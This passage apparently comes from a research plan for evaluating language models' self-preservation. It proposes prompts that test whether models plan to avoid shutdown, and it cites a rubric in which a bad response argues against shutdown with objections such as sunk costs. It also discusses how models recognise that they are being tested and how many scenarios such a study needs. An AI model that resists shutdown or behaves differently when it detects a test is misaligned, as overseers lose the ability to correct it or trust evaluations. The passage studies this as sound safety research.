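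Every model would then get the same scenarios with a pro, an anti and a neutral prompt. The pro prompt mainly tests whether the model can produce a plan to avoid shutdown, and the neutral prompt tests whether it tends to do so. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a suitable rule for judging responses to a user who is thinking of shutting down or replacing an AI system. A good response weighs the decision on its merits and offers help with the transition, while a bad one argues against shutdown with reasonable-sounding objections, such as sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. Such objections are sometimes correct, so the scenarios should include some in which shutdown is a mistake.

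Models of different sizes may also differ in how readily they recognize a test. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier could detect signs of this recognition in a model's internal activations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and rose again as the models grew. An experiment should therefore measure test recognition in each model rather than assume that it always increases with size.

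Finally, the experiment would need many more scenarios than InstrumentalEval's 76. Researchers would need about 2,700 independent scenarios for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 4.23 and 2.82 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 200 would be enough to detect the difference between the two finished OLMo-3 models. Asking the same question 30 times gives a better estimate of how a model answers that question, but it doesn't replace new scenarios.
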